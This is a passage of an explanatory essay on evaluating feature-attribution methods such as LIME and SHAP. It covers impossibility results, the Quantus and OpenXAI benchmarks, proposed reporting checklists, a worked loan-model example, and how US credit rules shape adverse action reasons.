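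Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. For one simple family of single-feature curves, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear contribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets and explained 20 inputs per network. They found the right answers by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recording the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling both whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature.

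The theorem does not apply to LIME because LIME is not complete, meaning that its weights need not add up to the difference between f(x) and an average output. Bilodeau and colleagues class LIME as a local method, along with plain gradients and SmoothGrad, and found that these three could outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients on simple tables. On images, where they treated each pixel as a feature, all five methods were comparable to guessing. They also proved that one can always determine from the plain gradient whether the output is sensitive to a feature, if the neighbourhood is small enough. LIME has no such guarantee, because its default neighbourhood for tables is so wide that the model's behaviour far from x also affects the weights.

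The theorem concerns what a user cannot learn from attribution methods that meet both its requirements, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. It does not imply that two methods must disagree, and it does not cover measures of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey misstate it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that disagreement among methods is unavoidable.

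*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a separate impossibility result and contrasts it with Bilodeau and colleagues' result, which it says concerns complex functions. This is only partly right, because their result needs a rich class of possible models, but the individual counterexamples can be as simple as the three income terms. *Sum-of-Parts* also claims that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

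Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. To answer the loan applicant's question, the bank could run its model on her application with incomes from 60,000 to 80,000 and see that her score never changes. This takes a few dozen runs, far fewer than LIME uses by default, and produces no weights to evaluate.

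## Would a standard evaluation procedure settle the matter?

A standard procedure would remove only some of the disagreement. Researchers would no longer get different results because of different code, different data or unreported settings, but they would still have to decide what an explanation is for.

One argument for a standard procedure is that it would make results comparable. For example, nobody can compare ABLE's fidelity scores with NDT-LIME's, because the two studies used different models and neighbourhoods. Fixing the procedure in advance would also leave researchers less room to pick the measure on which a new method scores best. It would also let people who use LIME at work refuse to rely on an explanation whose score was too low. Stefanowski lists the lack of standardised procedures among the field's difficulties and compares its stream of new methods to an earlier "illusion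 of progress" in research on classifiers. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) likewise calls the variety of evaluations a significant barrier to standard measures.

People who call for a standard may want to fix any of four things:

| What to fix | Problem it would address | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas and code | One name for several calculations | Whether the formula suits the purpose |
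| Test data and models | Scores from tests that differ in difficulty | Whether the results hold for the user's own model |
| Reporting | Missing settings, such as the kernel width | Whether the settings were good ones |
| Pass marks | Scores that users cannot interpret | How much error a particular use can tolerate |

### Shared code and shared tests

*Quantus*, a Python toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, offers shared formulas and code. Its description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists more than 35 measures in six categories, including faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Of the other three, localisation measures check whether the largest weights fall on the part of the input that people marked as relevant. Randomisation measures check whether the explanation changes when someone scrambles the model's parameters, and axiomatic measures check conditions such as contributions adding up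 to the output.

Many of these measures apply to LIME, and the toolkit accepts tabular data as well as images. It supports PyTorch and TensorFlow models, so someone explaining a random forest would probably have to write an adapter.

Two researchers who use the same toolkit may still test different versions of LIME. Quantus, for example, works with explanations from Captum, whose default sample for LIME is far smaller than the reference code's. The researchers could then get different scores even if they ran the same measure on the same network.

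Developers were still extending Quantus in 2025, when *Evaluate with the Inverse* added an evaluation method to it. Ecosyste.ms lists 26 releases. In December 2025, the repository listing *understandable-machine-intelligence-lab/Quantus* showed 58 open issues and a last change on 21 July.

OpenXAI, the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, also supplies data and models. It has one synthetic and seven real tables, with a logistic regression and a small neural network for each, so that everyone can explain the same 16 models. It includes LIME, five other explanation methods and a baseline that assigns random weights. Its eleven measures fall into three groups:

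| Measures | What they calculate |
|---|---|
| Six agreement measures | How closely an explanation matches a known answer, such as a logistic regression's coefficients |
| Two prediction gaps | How much the output changes when the evaluator alters the most important features, or the others |
| Three relative stability measures | The largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, the model's internal representation or its output |

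OpenXAI can also compare these scores between groups, such as men and women, to check whether one group gets worse explanations. Agarwal and colleagues criticised Quantus for lacking such fairness measures and using outdated measures of stability, so the two teams disagreed on what a standard toolkit should contain.

Two researchers could each follow a published framework exactly and have no measure in common, because none of OpenXAI's eleven measures corresponds to any of LEAF's five criteria. OpenXAI does not score the surrogate's fit to its neighbours, its agreement with the model at the input, or the similarity of repeated runs.

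OpenXAI also leaves the settings of each measure to its users. To compute a prediction gap, for instance, they must choose how many top features to alter and how to alter them. Han and colleagues found that the way features are altered can determine which method does best.

A ranking can be hard to interpret even when the data and models are fixed. The benchmark treats the logistic regression's coefficients as the correct explanation, and on the Adult Income data, plain gradients matched them almost perfectly and more closely than LIME did. But LIME scored slightly better on the prediction gap for important features, with 0.126 against 0.124 for plain gradients, where higher is better.

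The stability scores have a different problem. For the logistic regression on the German Credit data, the logarithms of the scores relative to changes in the input were as follows, with lower values better:

| Method | Score | Draws random samples? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.78 | no |
| Plain gradients | −0.01 | no |
| Gradient × Input | 0.47 | no |
| SmoothGrad | 8.87 | yes |
| LIME | 9.59 | yes |
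| SHAP | 10.01 | yes |
| Random weights | 12.84 | yes |

The methods that use random samples all score far worse than the others. As with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure, this is probably due more to noise between runs than to sensitivity to the input. A standard based on these scores would penalise LIME for poor input robustness when the actual fault was poor repeat stability.

Agarwal and colleagues promised public leaderboards and regular updates. A leaderboard needs upkeep because explanation software changes. SHAP, for example, has a new default limit on features, so a score from 2022 may not describe the explanations a user gets today.

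### Three proposals for better reporting

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, blame much of the confusion on poor documentation. They examined eleven surveys of evaluation measures from 2021 to 2025 and identified five recurring problems:

- Researchers introduce measures without stating which quality they target.
- They report results without the conditions under which the results are valid.
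- They seldom test how sensitive or stable a new measure is.
- They rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between measures.
- Many measures have no public code.

Their remedy is the XAI Evaluation Card, a form for anyone who proposes a new measure. The proposer states which quality the measure targets, whether people take part in the test, which models and data it suits, what it assumes, when it fails and how it relates to other measures. The proposer also explains how a method could score well without producing better explanations.

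Gipiškis and Kurasova filled in a card for the deletion test, which removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and tracks the model's confidence. They point out that a method could score well by choosing features whose removal makes the input look unnatural. The model's confidence would then drop even if those features had not mattered to the original prediction.

The sample card also appears to get the direction of its score wrong. The score is the area under the confidence curve, so a rapid drop produces a low score, but the card describes it as producing a high one. The form does not reveal the mistake because it has no field for the formula or for whether high or low values are better. Naretto and colleagues seem to have reached a wrong conclusion about stability through the same kind of confusion, so a field for the direction of the scale would be worth adding.

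Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest trying the card at workshops before adding it to existing conference checklists. They acknowledge that the card does not settle which qualities explanations should have. It also applies only to new measures, so a researcher comparing LIME with SHAP on existing measures would need a different form.

Sarpong and Commey provide one for studies that use feature attributions. Their checklist has ten items:

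1. the model and the output explained
2. the features and how the study displays them
3. the baseline
4. what it means for a feature to be absent, or which altered copies count as local
5. the sampling design
6. the mathematical conditions that the method meets
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty
8. a check that the explanation depends on the model or its training data
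9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known ways in which the method can fail in this setting

They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Following it would reveal many of the differences in settings that make LIME studies hard to compare. But the ninth item lets researchers choose their own measures, so they could still pick ones that make their results look good.

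One of Sarpong and Commey's own sample reports, on SHAP values for a credit model, shows that a completed form can still leave the reader uninformed. It gives an infidelity of 0.012 but no measure of stability, although the checklist requires one. Infidelity is a squared error and the model's output is a probability, so the explanation's predictions are typically off by about 11 percentage points. If the noise in the test usually changed the output by less than that, an explanation with every weight at zero would score better. The report would be more useful if it included the all-zero explanation's score for comparison.

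The checklist by Moshkovitz and colleagues concerns the purpose of the research more than its settings. It asks whether a paper

- defines its goal precisely, in terms of the intended use and users;
- makes a claim that an experiment could refute;
- tests faithfulness in a way that fits the goal;
- describes a concrete application;
- evaluates the method with people in the intended setting.

If the last is impossible, Moshkovitz and colleagues accept a formula that researchers have shown to predict how well people do on the task in question. By this rule, R² would count as evidence that LIME helps loan officers only after a study had found that officers make better decisions with high-R² explanations. The requirement is demanding, but meeting it would provide a basis for a pass mark, which none of the toolkits does.

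### A sample report for LIME

The following report explains one prediction by the earlier loan model, whose score stops rising at an income of 50,000. The applicant earns 44,000 and has lived at her address for three years, which gives her a score of 0.56. The numbers follow from the model's formula for a typical run.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To show the applicant how her score would respond to changes in her income or time at her address |
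| Output explained | Credit score, with approval above 0.5 |
| Features | Income and years at address, without bins |
| Neighbourhood | Normally distributed copies centred on the applicant, with standard deviations of 20,000 and two years |
| Kernel width | 0.75 in the reference code's formula, with distances in standard deviations |
| Sample size and fit | 5,000 neighbours, no ridge penalty |
| Weights | 0.069 per 10,000 of income and 0.040 per year |
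| Local concordance | Model 0.560, surrogate 0.536, same decision |
| Fidelity on fresh neighbours | Weighted R² of 0.89, typical error of 0.033 (R² would be 0 for a constant) |
| Repeat stability | Standard deviation between runs of 0.0005 for the income weight and 0.0003 for the other |
| Effect of the kernel width | Income weight of 0.089 at a width of 0.25 |
| Known limits | About 8% of neighbours have a negative income or number of years, and the weights are averages over the neighbourhood |

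The explanation does well on every measure, but it would still mislead the applicant. The surrogate implies that her score would rise by 0.14 if she earned another 20,000. It would rise by only 0.06, because the model adds nothing for income above 50,000. This explanation would pass a test that required an R² of at least 0.8.

In the full report, the income weight is 0.069 at one kernel width and 0.089 at another. The weight would be the same at both if the model were linear near the applicant, so the difference shows that it is not. This gives a bank a reason, which the R² alone would not, to run the model at several incomes and find where the score stops rising.

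### Arguments against a single score

Using a single score assumes that explanations have only one purpose. The same explanation could be good enough for a developer who wants to know how the model responds on average to applicants like this one, since its typical error is only 0.033. A pass mark strict enough to protect the applicant might reject explanations that are good enough for the developer.

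People can also optimise for a fixed measure. An explainer that gives the same weights for every input, for example, would get the top score on input robustness. Requiring several measures makes this harder, because such an explainer would usually do badly on fidelity. The risk of gaming is therefore a better argument against a single score than against standards in general.

A standard can also entrench a faulty formula. If an official body had adopted REVEL's conciseness measure or LEAF's equation for the nearest change as printed, compliant software would have reproduced their errors. But shared code lets many people look for such errors, which might never be found in one research group's private script. It seems sensible to standardise code early, with a clear way to correct it, and to wait for evidence before setting pass marks.

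Stefanowski describes a method that he and his colleagues developed for counterfactual explanations as an alternative to a single score. They generate several explanations and discard any explanation if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The user can then look at those that remain. This method would keep both explanations from the earlier example, the one with three features and an R² of 0.80 and the one with ten features and an R² of 0.92, because the first is shorter and the second is more accurate.

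If too many explanations remain, the method selects the one closest to an ideal point that combines the best score on each criterion. Users do not have to state their priorities, but the choice of scale can change how much each criterion counts. Suppose the evaluator measures conciseness as the share of 20 features left out. The short explanation is then 0.12 from the ideal point and the long one 0.35, so the method selects the short one. If the evaluator first rescales both criteria so that the worse explanation on each gets 0 and the better one gets 1, the two tie.

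### What US credit law can decide

Shanklin and colleagues examined how far a legal setting can narrow these choices. In the United States, a creditor who refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this duty, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. It does not require the creditor to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or to use any particular method for selecting the reasons.

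Their example is a procedure that Nair and colleagues proposed at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied to patent it. The procedure combines related features into factors and uses a version of SHAP to divide among them the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice then names the factors that contributed most.

The choice of reference can change the reason that the applicant receives. Suppose the loan model refuses someone who earns 30,000 and has lived at the same address for three years, with a score of 0.42:

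| Reference profile | Reference score | Contribution of income | Contribution of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34,000 and five years | 0.54 | 0.04 | **0.08** |
| 80,000 and six years | 0.74 | **0.20** | 0.12 |

A notice with one reason would name time at the address if the bank used the first profile, and income if it used the second. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice must explain why the bank refused the application instead of approving it, and is meant to show applicants where they fell short. One of the official interpretation's two example methods also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

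This argument is persuasive, but the other official example uses the average of all applicants. So the purpose of the notices supports a reference near the threshold more clearly than the text of the rules does.

The legal setting does not determine how to treat interactions between factors. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments independently raise the log-odds by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The procedure divides the joint effect equally, so the first two factors get 2 each, and a notice listing two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would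 give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing. Both factors would then get zero, although together they account for the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, because dividing responsibility fairly and showing applicants what to correct are both reasonable aims. A regulator who prescribed one formula would have to decide which aim matters more.
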